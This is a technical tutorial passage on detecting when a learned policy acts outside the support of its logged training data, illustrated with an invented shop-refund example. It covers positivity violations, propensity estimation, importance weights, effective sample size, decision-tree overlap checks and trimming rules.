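# Detecting when a learned policy acts outside the support of its training data

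## What it means for a policy to leave its training data

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Examples include a doctor's prescribing habits, a lender's approval rules, a robot's controller and a language model, whose situations are prompts and whose actions are responses. Developers often have to learn a policy from records of past decisions because the alternative is trial and error, which no hospital would let a program use on patients. But the records cover only what earlier decision-makers did. A new policy that acts differently will eventually take an action or meet a situation for which there are few or no recorded cases, and then nobody can tell from the records what will happen.

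Statisticians who work on causal inference, which estimates the effects of actions, call this a positivity violation. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on fixed datasets, call the actions out-of-distribution. In both fields, the logging policy is the one, human or machine, whose decisions produced the data, and the target policy is the one somebody wants to evaluate or deploy. The propensity of an action is the logging policy's probability of taking it in a given situation. The support is the set of situations and actions that have positive probability under the process that generated the data.

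In an invented example, a shop has a log of 1,000 refund requests and its staff's decisions on them. A new automated policy would approve half of the requests in every size group.

| Size of request | Requests in the log | Staff approvals | Staff approval rate | New policy's approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under £100 | 700 | 350 | 50% | 50% |
| £100 to £500 | 250 | 20 | 8% | 50% |
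| Above £500 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The staff are the logging policy and the automated rule is the target policy. The rule would approve about 500 of the same requests: 350 small, 125 mid-sized and 25 large. The log has plenty of evidence on small approvals, but it has only 20 mid-sized approvals to compare with the rule's 125, and no large approvals to compare with its 25.

### The positivity condition

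The condition goes back to Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), who defined the propensity score in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* as the probability that a person receives a treatment, given the characteristics observed beforehand. They wanted to estimate the average difference between people's outcomes with and without the treatment, but only one of these outcomes can be observed for each person. Treated people can instead be compared with similar untreated people, provided both exist. Rosenbaum and Rubin therefore assumed that the propensity score lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every combination of characteristics. They also assumed that, among people with the same characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how they would respond. A properly run randomised trial meets both assumptions by design.

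Their version demands a positive probability of both treatments because it compares treating everyone with treating no one. Judging a policy takes less. Wen, Marcus and Young (2023), in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, give the general form: wherever the target policy gives an action positive probability, the logging policy must too. With π for the target policy, β for the logging policy, a for an action and x for a situation that can arise in the data and under the target policy:

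π(a | x) > 0 implies β(a | x) > 0.

Positivity requires the logging policy to cover the target policy's actions, but not the reverse. If the logging policy takes actions that the target policy never takes, some data goes unused. A rule that refuses every request above £500 would satisfy positivity on the refund log, since the staff refused all 50 of those requests. A rule that approves half of them would satisfy it only if the staff could have approved such a request.

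Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, show where the positivity assumption is needed in calculating an action's average outcome across a population. That average is the sum, over groups of similar people, of the group's average outcome under the action times the group's share of the population. Outcomes under the action are observed only for people who received it, so the analyst uses the average among each group's recipients. If a group has no recipients, that average is undefined and the analyst cannot compute the sum. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use the same distinction to split a target policy's average outcome into two parts. The data determine the part from cases where the logging policy's probability of the action is positive, but not the part from cases where that probability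 is zero.

Many definitions are slightly stricter than requiring a probability above zero. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires the propensity to stay a fixed distance from both 0 and 1. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small threshold on the share of logged actions in a state. The mid-sized approvals in the refund log, for example, count as supported with a threshold of 5% but not with one of 10%.

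### Situations, actions and sequences

A policy can leave its data in three ways, and they call for different checks.

One way a policy can leave its training data is by meeting an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the shop starts selling holidays and a customer asks for a refund on a cancelled flight. The log contains no similar request, approved or refused, so the set of supported actions is empty under the definition used by *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors*. The usual positivity condition does not catch this because, as Chatton and colleagues point out, it applies only to groups that occur in the population under study, and a population of shop refunds contains no flights. Whoever checks the policy therefore has to check separately whether the situations in deployment also occur in the log.

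Another case is an untried action in a familiar situation, such as approving an £800 refund when the shop has had 50 of these requests and has never paid one. Positivity is about exactly this case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the central danger of learning from a fixed dataset, because the training procedure must assign values to actions whose consequences are not in the dataset.

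The remaining one is harder to spot because every step looks familiar and only the sequence is new. Staff approve 8% of mid-sized requests. If they decide each case independently, about one in 2,000 customers who make three such requests gets all three approved (0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08). Under the new policy, one in eight does. McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds*, explain that positivity is difficult to satisfy over long sequences because each person must have some chance of every sequence under comparison, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 sequences. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) reports that, in practice, the problem appears as treatment rules that are close to deterministic or treatment paths that hardly anyone follows.

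Whether a new sequence of familiar steps counts as leaving the training data depends on what the description of a situation includes. If the description holds everything about the past that affects the outcome, each step can be considered separately, and a policy can join pieces of different logged sequences into one that no log contains. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a policy that finds the shortest path to a goal from fragments of other journeys. But a customer whose first two claims succeeded may start to send in weaker ones. The description then needs to include the history, and a new sequence is a new situation. Wen and colleagues accordingly state positivity at each step given the whole measured past. A policy that improves on its predecessor will encounter this problem even without any outside change, because acting differently takes it to different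 states.

### Impossible, or only absent from the sample

In *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (2010), Petersen, Porter and colleagues say violations occur when some subgroups "rarely or never" receive a treatment. A violation is structural if the subgroup could not have received the treatment, and practical if it could have but the sample contains few or no instances.

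*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) calls structural violations deterministic and practical violations stochastic. A structural violation is a problem of identifiability, because even unlimited data from the same source would not settle the answer without further assumptions. A practical violation is a problem of estimability, because more data could settle the answer but the sample is too sparse. A structural violation always leaves a gap in the sample, but a gap can also occur by chance. The paper gives the example of a table of 246 people with one subgroup of 15, all of whom took the action. The same table could arise because members of that subgroup cannot go without the action, or because each had only a 1% chance of going without it, in which case all 15 would take it 86% of the time.

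Fifty refusals in a row also don't establish whether staff can't approve refunds above £500 or just rarely do. If the true approval rate is p, and staff decide each request independently, the chance of 50 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.058. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. More data from the same shop will eventually include approvals if a supervisor can authorise them and seldom does, but not if the payment software blocks them.

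Telling these apart requires knowledge from outside the data. Chatton and colleagues faced this problem in a survey of university students. Of the 1,175 who had experienced violence in childhood, 22 shared a certain combination of parental education levels, and none of the 22 reported high religious involvement. The researchers attributed such gaps to chance, since parents' education doesn't rule out religious involvement. Estimated propensities can also mislead. Zivich and colleagues fitted a random forest, a flexible machine-learning model, to their table. With a minimum of ten observations in each of its final groupings, the forest gave estimates close to those of a simple regression, but with a minimum of five, it could estimate a propensity of zero. The question is easier when the logging policy is a program with known probabilities, as Khan and colleagues assume, but the propensities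 for human decisions are almost always unknown.

Practical and structural violations also have different remedies. More data can fix a practical violation, although no finite sample will cover every value of a continuous quantity such as exact age. A statistical model can fill the gaps, but this requires assuming that the model has the right form. For a structural violation, the analyst has to change the question, for example by considering a narrower population or a different policy, or add outside assumptions.

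### Ratios and KL divergence

The probability ratio for an action is the target policy's probability of taking it divided by the logging policy's. It measures the gap between the two policies on that action, and for a logged action it is also the importance weight. Approvals have a ratio of 1 for small requests and 0.5 / 0.08 = 6.25 for mid-sized ones. For large requests, the ratio is about 8.6 if the staff's true approval rate is at the top of the range that the log allows, 500 if that rate is one in a thousand, and infinite if it is zero. When ratios are large, a few cases can dominate an estimate. This reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative.

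KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the actions of the first policy:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a | x) log [π(a | x) / β(a | x)], summed over actions a.

In natural logarithms, KL(π ‖ β) is 0 for small requests and 0.61 for mid-sized ones. For large requests it is infinite if the staff could never approve them. The order of the two policies matters. Averaging over the staff's actions instead gives only 0.69 for large requests, because the staff only ever refuse them. Averaging across the whole log can also hide a large difference on one action. If the staff's true approval rate for large requests is one in a thousand, KL(π ‖ β) across the log is only about 0.29, even though the two policies' probabilities of approving a large request differ 500-fold.

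### Why accuracy inside the data does not carry over

A model that fits the available data well may still be wrong where there are no data. Suppose the shop trains a model to predict which approved refunds will turn out to be fraudulent, and it does well on approvals held back from training, none of which exceeds £500. One model could predict that 5% of £800 refunds are fraudulent and another that 60% are, yet both could make the same predictions for every held-back case, so testing on those cases cannot distinguish them. Khan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a curve that fits the observed outcomes and extends into a region without any. Using the curve there requires an assumption they call "strong and unverifiable".

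The assumption may still be true. If fraud does rise in a straight line with the amount, a straight line fitted below £500 will also work above it, and Khan and colleagues accept this for correctly specified models. But the reason to believe in the straight line has to come from somewhere other than the log. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, describes a number reported without overlap as "extrapolation from the outcome model, not evidence from data". His examples support this. Six estimates of the weight people gain after quitting smoking, based on 1,566 people with good overlap between quitters and smokers, fell between 3.32 and 3.39 kg. On a job-training dataset with poor overlap, the methods diverged sharply.

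A correction step also can't help where it lacks labelled data. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of labelled cases to correct a model's predictions on a larger set. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* warns that when a subgroup has few or no labels, the labels can't reveal or repair the model's errors, and that large-sample guarantees may then be falsely reassuring. A system that learns by acting would discover its error when it tried the overrated action and got a poor result, but a system that learns from a fixed log can't run that test, so the error remains.

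### Leaving the data and doing harm

An action outside the data is not necessarily a bad one. The staff may have been too cautious in refusing large requests, and half of those customers may have had a good claim. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) offers some evidence from halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, with policies trained on three datasets. On two of the datasets, beneficial actions outside the data substantially outnumbered detrimental ones. On the third, which included expert demonstrations, the two were about equal, presumably because an expert leaves less room for improvement. These results cover only one simulated robot, but they are enough to show that a policy can leave the support without causing harm.

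A policy can also fail without leaving its training data. The new refund policy treats small requests just as the staff did, so if a third of those approvals go to fraudsters, it will repeat the loss even though it has ample data for every decision. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can discard a neural network's correct predictions and accept wrong ones, and experiments on popular test datasets confirmed this.

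A model can be uncertain about an input that resembles its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises detection methods that treat high uncertainty, or a large distance between a model's internal features, as if it meant that an input came from outside the training distribution. A £90 refund request with a smudged receipt is hard to judge, even though requests like it are familiar from the training data. The shop can count the losses among its 350 small approvals before it deploys a policy, but to measure losses on large refunds it would have to start paying them.

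## Checking overlap in logged decisions

Before the shop switches on its refund rule, it can use the log to check how many of the kinds of decisions the rule will make have already been tried by staff. An analyst chooses which facts about a request to consider, estimates the probability that staff would approve it given those facts (the propensity), and compares that with the rule's probability of approving it. The comparison gives each logged case an importance weight. A few very large weights, or a small effective sample size, suggest that the log contains little evidence about part of the rule's behaviour. The analyst then has to describe that part in terms a shop manager can act on, such as "requests above £500" rather than "cases with a propensity below 0.01".

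### Choosing the variables

So far, the staff's propensity has depended only on the size of a request. Suppose they also favour regular customers, who commit less fraud. The 20 mid-sized approvals would then go mostly to honest people, and would make a rule that approves half of everybody look safer than it is. Customer history is a confounder, a variable that affects both the decision and the outcome, so the analyst has to include it in the variables that describe each request. Those variables must also include every one that the new rule uses, because positivity is about how the two policies act in the same situation.

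Analysts should usually leave out variables that affect the decision but not the outcome. Suppose the shop assigns requests to clerks at random, and one clerk never approves anything above £100. Including the clerk's name creates a group with no approvals above £100, even though other clerks' decisions on the same kind of request provide the evidence. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, cite existing advice to drop such variables and argue for more general methods that remove information about how people came to receive a treatment while keeping the confounders.

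Hundreds of candidate variables are too many to review by hand. *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (Moral Hernández, Higuera-Cabañes and Ibraín, 2026) describes a procedure for decisions such as how much of a defaulted debt a bank should forgive. A machine-learning model picks out the variables that predict the decision. A separate step looks for variables that noticeably change the correlation between decision and outcome, or that predict the outcome at a given decision. Algorithms then generate a graph of causes and effects, which experts correct. The paper tests the pipeline on synthetic data modelled on debt collection. Neither the algorithms nor the experts can include a confounder that nobody recorded, and an overlap check won't reveal that it is missing.

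### Estimating and comparing propensities

The analyst has to estimate the logging policy's action probabilities unless the policy is a program that records them. Analysts usually do this with a regression or a machine-learning classifier that predicts the action from the chosen variables. The refund log has only three groups, so the staff's approval rate in each group is enough to estimate them.

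The next step is to plot the estimated propensities separately for people who received each action. If the two curves cover the same range, each group has counterparts in the other. Karim recommends publishing this plot, along with the share of cases that fall outside a range chosen in advance. In the data on smoking and weight gain, the estimated probability of quitting ran from 0.044 to 0.759, and no case fell outside the chosen range. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (Naimi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for 7,923 pregnancies, of which 2,045 involved a diet high in vegetables. They judged the overlap fair.

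These plots were designed to compare two treatments. When evaluating a policy, only the actions it would take matter, so a very predictable logging policy can still provide good evidence if it usually takes the same actions as the target policy. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this with rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20% of customers who seem most likely to respond to an offer. Li built artificial logs from five datasets and varied how predictable the logging policy was and how much it agreed with the target. Disagreement affected overlap much more than predictability, which hardly changed it when both policies used the same scores. At the most predictable setting, estimates based on weighting were off by more than 10% in 8% of the test settings when the two policies shared scores, and in 32% when the logging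 policy used unrelated ones.

When an action is an amount rather than a choice from a list, the propensity of any exact amount is close to zero. Moral Hernández and colleagues therefore use ranges. They predict the share of a debt that the bank would normally forgive for a given client, model how much the actual decisions vary around that prediction, and calculate the probability that a decision falls within a range, such as 40% to 50%. If that probability is below a small tolerance, the range counts as an overlap violation for that client.

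### Importance weights and effective sample size

A logged case's importance weight is the new policy's probability of taking the logged action divided by the logging policy's probability of taking it. This weight is roughly the number of the new policy's decisions that the case represents.

| Logged decision | Cases | Weight of each | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small request, approved or refused | 700 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 700 |
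| Mid-sized request, approved | 20 | 0.5 / 0.08 = 6.25 | 125 |
| Mid-sized request, refused | 230 | 0.5 / 0.92 = 0.54 | 125 |
| Large request, refused | 50 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 | 25 |
| Large request, approved | 0 | none | 0 |

The largest weights belong to the 20 mid-sized approvals. If one more of them had turned out to be fraudulent, the estimated number of frauds under the new rule would go up by 6.25. The effective sample size turns this unevenness into a single number:

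ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of cases when the weights are equal, and it falls as they become more uneven. *Importance sampling for weighted binary random matrices with specified margins* (2013) traces this measure to work by Kong and colleagues in 1994 and calls it a rough diagnostic. In the refund log, the weights sum to 975 and their squares to about 1,562, so the effective sample size is 975² / 1,562, or about 609 out of 1,000.

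That total looks healthy mostly because of the 700 small requests, where the two policies behave identically. For the mid-sized requests alone, the effective sample size is about 74 out of 250. The large requests lower the total even less, because each refusal gets a weight of 0.5 and the approvals that the new rule would make get no weight, since the log contains none.

The only sign of these approvals in the weights is that the weights average 0.975 instead of 1. The 0.025 shortfall is the share of the rule's decisions, 25 in 1,000, that would be approvals of large requests. This shortfall is easy to overlook. If the analyst used the true propensities instead of estimating them from the log, chance alone would typically move the average by about as much.

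*Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) proposes abandoning weighting if the effective sample size is below 50% of the sample or the largest weight is more than 100 times the median. The refund log passes both tests, with an effective sample size of 61% and a largest weight 6.25 times the median. The retail study's data had a higher effective sample size, 93.5%, although one group was 90 times as likely as the other to appear in the data (90% against 1%) and the largest weight was 681,289 times the smallest. The effective sample size can stay high despite such a wide range when the extreme weights are tiny, because tiny weights barely affect the formula.

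The standardised mean difference, like the weight ratio, did reveal the problem in the retail data. It is the gap between two groups' averages on a variable, measured in standard deviations. After weighting, it should be close to zero, and the study's limit is 0.10, but it was still 2.197. The same check works on the refund log, provided the analyst applies it to request size or something closely related. Large requests make up 5% of the weighted refusals and none of the weighted approvals, a standardised difference of about 0.32.

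Effective sample size may also be a poor guide when a company has one log and several candidate policies, which is the usual case. In Li's experiments, it was fairly good at picking out which of many artificial logs would produce bad estimates. But when Li ranked candidates and budgets within each of 450 logs, a higher effective sample size tended to go with better estimates in only 58% of them.

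### Chi-squared divergence, and why a sample can miss it

The effective sample size in a log is an estimate of something about the two policies themselves. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) sets out the derivation. Write w for the weight and n for the number of cases, and divide the formula by n:

ESS / n = (average of w)² / (average of w²).

In a large sample, both averages approach their expected values under the logging policy, written E[w] and E[w²]. If positivity holds, E[w] is 1, because each action has weight π/β and occurs with probability β. Multiplying the two cancels β and leaves the target policy's probabilities, which sum to 1. The fraction therefore approaches 1 / E[w²].

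Chi-squared divergence is the expected squared distance of the weight from 1:

χ²(π ‖ β) = E[(w − 1)²] = E[w²] − 2E[w] + 1 = E[w²] − 1.

Substituting this gives the identity

ESS / n = 1 / (1 + χ²(π ‖ β)).

A divergence of 1 halves the effective sample size, and a divergence of 9 cuts it to a tenth. The identity requires positivity, which *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) states as a condition. If the target policy takes an action that the logging policy never takes, the divergence is infinite and the true effective fraction is zero.

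The formula always gives a number between 1 and n, so it never gives zero for any sample. For the refund log, the result can be far off, because the true effective fraction depends heavily on the staff's approval rate for large requests, which could be anywhere from zero to about 6%.

| True approval rate for large requests | Chance of 50 refusals in a row | Chi-squared divergence | True ESS / n |
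| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.8% | 5% | 0.78 | 56% |
| 1% | 61% | 1.8 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 13 | 7% |
| 0 | 100% | infinite | 0 |

The log's figure of 61% is too high in every row. If the true approval rate were 0.1%, a single approval would have a weight of 500 and sharply reduce the effective sample size, but 95% of logs with 50 large requests would contain no approvals of them. If the rate were zero, the approvals that would have infinite weight would never occur, so the figure would stay at 61% even with a billion logged requests.

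KL divergence would be an even weaker warning sign. *Context-aware surrogate modeling* relates it to chi-squared divergence by the inequality e^KL ≤ 1 + χ², so ESS / n can't exceed e^−KL. With a true rate of 0.1%, the log's KL divergence of 0.29 would allow an effective fraction as high as 75%, but the actual fraction is 7%. The gap is this large because chi-squared divergence squares the 500-fold ratio, while KL divergence only takes its logarithm.

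Many analysts instead check the variance of their weighted estimate, which can be low even when the estimate is badly wrong. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that, for any chosen tolerance, the estimate will probably pass this check by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however different the two distributions are. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes how a sample can contain many relevant cases with moderate weights but miss the rare ones with large weights, so the variance looks fine while the estimate is far too low.

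Effective sample size is also calculated without using outcomes. According to *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), an estimate's precision depends on how well the data match the target policy's probabilities multiplied by the size of the outcome. If large refunds cost ten times as much as the others, a gap in the data on large refunds matters more than you would expect from their 2.5% share of decisions.

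### When the propensity model is wrong

All of these checks rely on the propensities, so a bad propensity model can hide a gap completely. Suppose the analyst leaves out request size and gives every request the overall approval rate of 37%. Every approval then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.37 = 1.35 and every refusal a weight of 0.5 / 0.63 = 0.79. The weights average exactly 1, and the effective sample size rises from 609 to 932. The results look much better with this worse model because it assigns a 37% chance of approval even to requests that staff always refuse.

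Li found the same effect on a larger scale. With exact propensities, the effective sample size had a 0.85 chance of correctly ranking a bad estimate as riskier than a good one. The chance was 0.84 with a flexible machine-learning model and 0.54 with logistic regression, where 0.5 is a coin flip. With one average propensity for everybody, it was 0.05, so the check was almost always wrong.

Li traces this to how effective sample size is calculated. When the target policy always takes one particular action, effective sample size depends on how often the logged action matches it and how uneven the weights of the matching cases are. A constant propensity makes those weights equal, so effective sample size then depends only on the matching rate, which in Li's logs was highest where the true propensities were most extreme.

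The check still worked with the flexible model, but that model worsened the weighted estimates the most because it produced much larger weights. Li's logging policies were hard to estimate, and simpler real policies might cause fewer problems. Propensities in the benchmark never fell below 2%, so the benchmark doesn't test how the check performs when some actions are impossible.

An overfitted model can also show a gap where none exists. Staff approve small requests half of the time, so if a model splits the 700 small requests into groups of three, about 29 groups will contain no approvals by chance. The model will then estimate propensities near zero for ordinary requests, much as Zivich and colleagues' random forest did. Karim therefore warns that poor overlap in the estimated propensities doesn't establish a structural violation. Refitting the model with larger groups, or estimating each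 case's propensity from data that exclude it, will often remove a false gap.

### Describing the uncovered group

The refund log has one variable, so the gap is easy to see. With twenty variables, an analyst might find 50 cases with very low propensities and not know what they have in common. Checking the variables one at a time isn't enough, because both actions can occur at every age and every income without both occurring among older people on low incomes. The propensity plot can also hide a gap, because two quite different groups may have the same score.

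*A discriminative approach for finding and characterizing positivity violations using decision trees* (Karavani, Bak and Shimoni, 2019) addresses this with a method called PositiviTree, which trains a decision tree to predict which action each case received. The tree splits the data on one variable at a time, choosing the split that best separates the actions, until it has divided the cases into small groups called leaves. A leaf with only one action is a possible violation, and the splits leading to it describe the cases involved. On the refund log, a tree would find a leaf of 50 requests above £500, none of them approved.

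A tree that keeps splitting eventually gives each case its own leaf, so Karavani and colleagues restrict its growth and choose the settings by testing on held-out data. They then train a random forest, a collection of trees that each use a random part of the data and variables, and count how many trees put each case in a one-sided leaf. If few do, the gap is probably a fluke. If most do, the gap is consistent in the data, but it could still be due to which cases the log happened to include.

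They also calculate how likely a leaf is to arise by chance. If staff treated large requests like any others, the probability of no approvals among 50 would be about 4 in 100 billion. That rules out equal treatment, but staff may still occasionally approve a large request.

The researchers tried the method on an artificial dataset with two variables, in which both actions occurred everywhere except where both variables were positive. Each variable looked balanced on its own, but the tree found that region. On the smoking data, where Karim's propensities also overlap well, the method found no consistent violation. These two examples don't show how often the method misses a real gap.

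Karavani and colleagues let the user decide how lopsided a leaf must be before it counts as lacking overlap. Their example is a leaf with 10,000 untreated people over 60 and one treated person, who would have to represent all the others. The mid-sized refunds, with 20 approvals in 250, are a milder case of the same imbalance. Someone checking a policy can also ignore a leaf without approvals if the new policy would never approve anyone in it.

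*Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method, BICauseTree, which splits on whichever variable differs most between the treated and untreated groups. The goal is to produce leaves within which treatment is close to random, so that the same tree can estimate effects and mark the leaves where no estimate is possible.

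### Images, text and other inputs with many variables

Adding variables makes a hidden confounder less likely, because the missing factor may be among them. But each one also makes the logged action easier to predict, and overlap requires that the action not be too predictable. D'Amour and colleagues worked out how severe this conflict becomes as the number of variables grows.

Strict overlap requires every propensity to lie between some fixed η and 1 − η. With η = 0.1, no classifier can predict which action a case received with more than 90% accuracy, however many variables it uses. If every variable added a little independent information about the action, a classifier could combine them and would eventually pass 90%. So under strict overlap, the average new information per variable must shrink towards zero as the number of variables grows.

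Their main theorem puts a number on this. Let p be the number of variables, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, which is large when the variables are strongly correlated. If half of the cases receive each action, the average difference between the two groups' means is at most

√(λ / p) × √(1 / (η(1 − η)) − 4).

The second factor comes from a limit on the chi-squared divergence between the two groups. For p independent variables with a variance of 1 and η = 0.1, the groups can differ by at most 2.67 / √p standard deviations per variable on average. That is 0.84 with 10 variables, 0.27 with 100, and 0.027 with 10,000. Thousands of independent variables would therefore have to be almost perfectly balanced, which is normal in a randomised trial but hard to believe of decisions that people make for reasons.

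The bound doesn't shrink if the variables are so strongly correlated that λ grows as fast as p. Overlap can also hold if the decision depends on only a few of the variables, or on some simple underlying factor, provided there is overlap in those.

D'Amour and colleagues proved their results for a choice between two treatments and did not test them on images or text, so applying them there is an inference. A photograph of a receipt has millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, and if the clerk looks only at the total, the photographs have as much overlap as the table of amounts. Poor overlap is more likely when the decision responds to many details at once. A clerk who reads a long complaint may react to its tone, its wording and the customer's excuses, so few letters may have had a real chance of both outcomes.

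The analyst could reduce each letter to a short summary, which would improve the measured overlap. But if the summary leaves out something that affected both the clerk's decision and the risk of fraud, it creates a hidden confounder. Long histories also make overlap harder to achieve, because every past step adds more variables. The safest solution is to randomise some decisions while collecting the data. If a program chooses between two actions by coin flip in a random 20% of cases, each action has a propensity of at least 10%, however complicated the input is.

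If a classifier can predict the logged actions with high accuracy, an existing log probably has poor overlap. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of cases with propensities between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − accuracy) / η. If a classifier can predict the logged action for 99% of new cases, at most 10% of cases have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, and an analyst who kept only those would discard at least 90% of the log. Low accuracy doesn't show that overlap is good. The best classifier for the refund log predicts a refusal every time and is right for only 63% of requests, even though the large requests have no overlap.

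### Sequences of decisions

The weight of a sequence of decisions is the product of the weights of its steps. One mid-sized approval has a weight of 6.25, three in a row have 244, and ten have about 91 million. If staff decide independently, E[w²] multiplies in the same way. It is about 3.4 for one mid-sized request, so the effective fraction is 29% after one decision, under 3% after three, and about 1 in 200,000 after ten. A million logged sequences of ten requests would have an effective sample size of about five. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) gives the general result that the number of samples needed for the same accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

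Medicine has many sequences of treatment decisions, and researchers often don't check them for overlap. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned positivity (overlap) and only 20 reported a check for violations. Studies that used reinforcement learning generally left out causal assumptions more often than those that used the standard causal methods for treatments over time.

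*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applies one of the usual causal checks to a well-known reinforcement learning problem, the treatment of sepsis. Research on this problem aims to learn which doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) reduce deaths within 90 days. The data cover up to 72 hours per patient in four-hour steps, so each sequence has at most 18 steps. Each treatment has five dose levels, which gives 25 possible actions at every step.

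Doctors give sicker patients different doses, so patients on different doses differ from the start. Spear and colleagues estimated the propensity of each dose, weighted patients by the inverse of the product of their propensities, and compared the average characteristics of patients who had received different sequences. If the propensities are right and no confounder is missing, the weighted groups should look alike. The differences between them never all met the usual cut-off of 0.25, so the researchers also used an easier test of whether weighting made the groups more alike.

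Weighting helped for only the first two steps on held-out data. The team then repeated the analysis with shorter sequences and with only the fluid doses, which reduced the 25 actions to five.

| Longest sequence included | Steps improved by weighting, 25 actions | Steps improved by weighting, 5 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 steps | 2 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 2 | 5 |
| 8 steps | 3 | 4 |
| 13 steps | 2 | 4 |
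| 18 steps | 2 | 4 |

Reducing the number of actions helped more than shortening the sequences. Part of the gain may have come from better propensity estimates, because five actions are easier to predict than 25, but the study couldn't separate this from the effect of having more patients per action. Shortening the sequences added one step at most, and the results are averages of only two random splits of the data.

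The check is weaker at later steps because fluids and vasopressors are supposed to change a patient's condition. Patients who received different doses early on should therefore differ later, even if every propensity is correct. Some of the growing imbalance may be an effect of treatment. It may also come from the enormous variance of the weights, and some values were too large for the computer to store. The results are a good reason to distrust long weighted sequences, but they don't establish that the sepsis studies are biased or that any particular treatment sequence lacks support.

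Spear and colleagues found that common ways of limiting large weights made the check misleading. Clipping, for example, caps each weight. After enough steps almost every patient's weight reaches the cap, so patients count almost equally and the comparison is nearly the same as one using unweighted data. The groups then appeared to become more alike as the sequences got longer. Rescaling the weights by their average produced the same false trend.

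## Trimming, reweighting and abstaining

The shop's analyst now knows that the log has few mid-sized approvals and no large ones. She can drop requests of those sizes from the analysis, or keep some and give them less weight. The shop can also restrict the new policy so that it decides some requests and passes the rest to staff. Statisticians developed the usual cut-offs for analysis, and a cut-off that improves the estimate of an average may be a poor guide to which customers' requests the policy should decide.

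### Why dropping cases can improve an estimate

Suppose the shop wants to know how much more customers spend over the next year if staff approve their refunds instead of refusing them. Trimming drops the cases whose propensities are too extreme for this comparison. *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) shows which cases to drop for the most precise estimate.

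Take a group of n requests, of which staff approve a share e. The estimated effect is the average spending after the ne approvals minus the average after the n(1 − e) refusals. If spending has the same variance σ² everywhere, the variance of this difference is

σ² / (ne) + σ² / (n(1 − e)) = σ²k / n, where k = 1 / (e(1 − e)).

The value of k is 4 when staff approve half of the requests, 13.6 when they approve 8%, and infinite when they approve none. Averaging the groups' estimates in proportion to group size gives an overall estimate with variance σ²S / N², where N is the number of cases and S is the sum of their k values.

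Adding one case raises S by k and N by 1. Since (N + 1)² is about N²(1 + 2/N), the variance falls only if k is less than 2S/N, twice the average k of the cases already included. The most precise subset therefore contains the cases with k below some limit. Because k depends only on e, this means keeping the cases with propensities between some α and 1 − α.

The 700 small requests have an average k of 4, so the limit is 8. The mid-sized requests are well over that limit, and including them would raise the variance by 20%, even though the sample would grow from 700 to 950.

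The best α depends on the log. In an earlier version of the paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), Crump and colleagues calculated it for a range of artificial propensity distributions and compared the results with a fixed cut-off of 0.1. The variance with the fixed cut-off was never more than 1.04 times the minimum, which is the basis for the rule of thumb that keeps propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. They also calculated the optimal cut-off for a dataset of 185 trainees from a job-training programme and 2,490 people from a general survey. It was 0.066 and kept only 312 of the 2,675 people.

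On the refund log, the rule of thumb removes 300 requests, but only 50 of them belong to a group without approvals. The other 250 are the mid-sized requests, including the 20 that staff approved. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* describes a less drastic rule by Stürmer and colleagues. Its first step removes only the cases outside the range of propensities that both groups share. On the refund log, that step removes only the 50 large requests.

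The rule of thumb can also be too strict for judging a policy, because it was built for comparing two treatments. If staff approve 95% of refund requests under £10, the rule drops all of them, even when the new policy would approve every one.

### Capping and overlap weights

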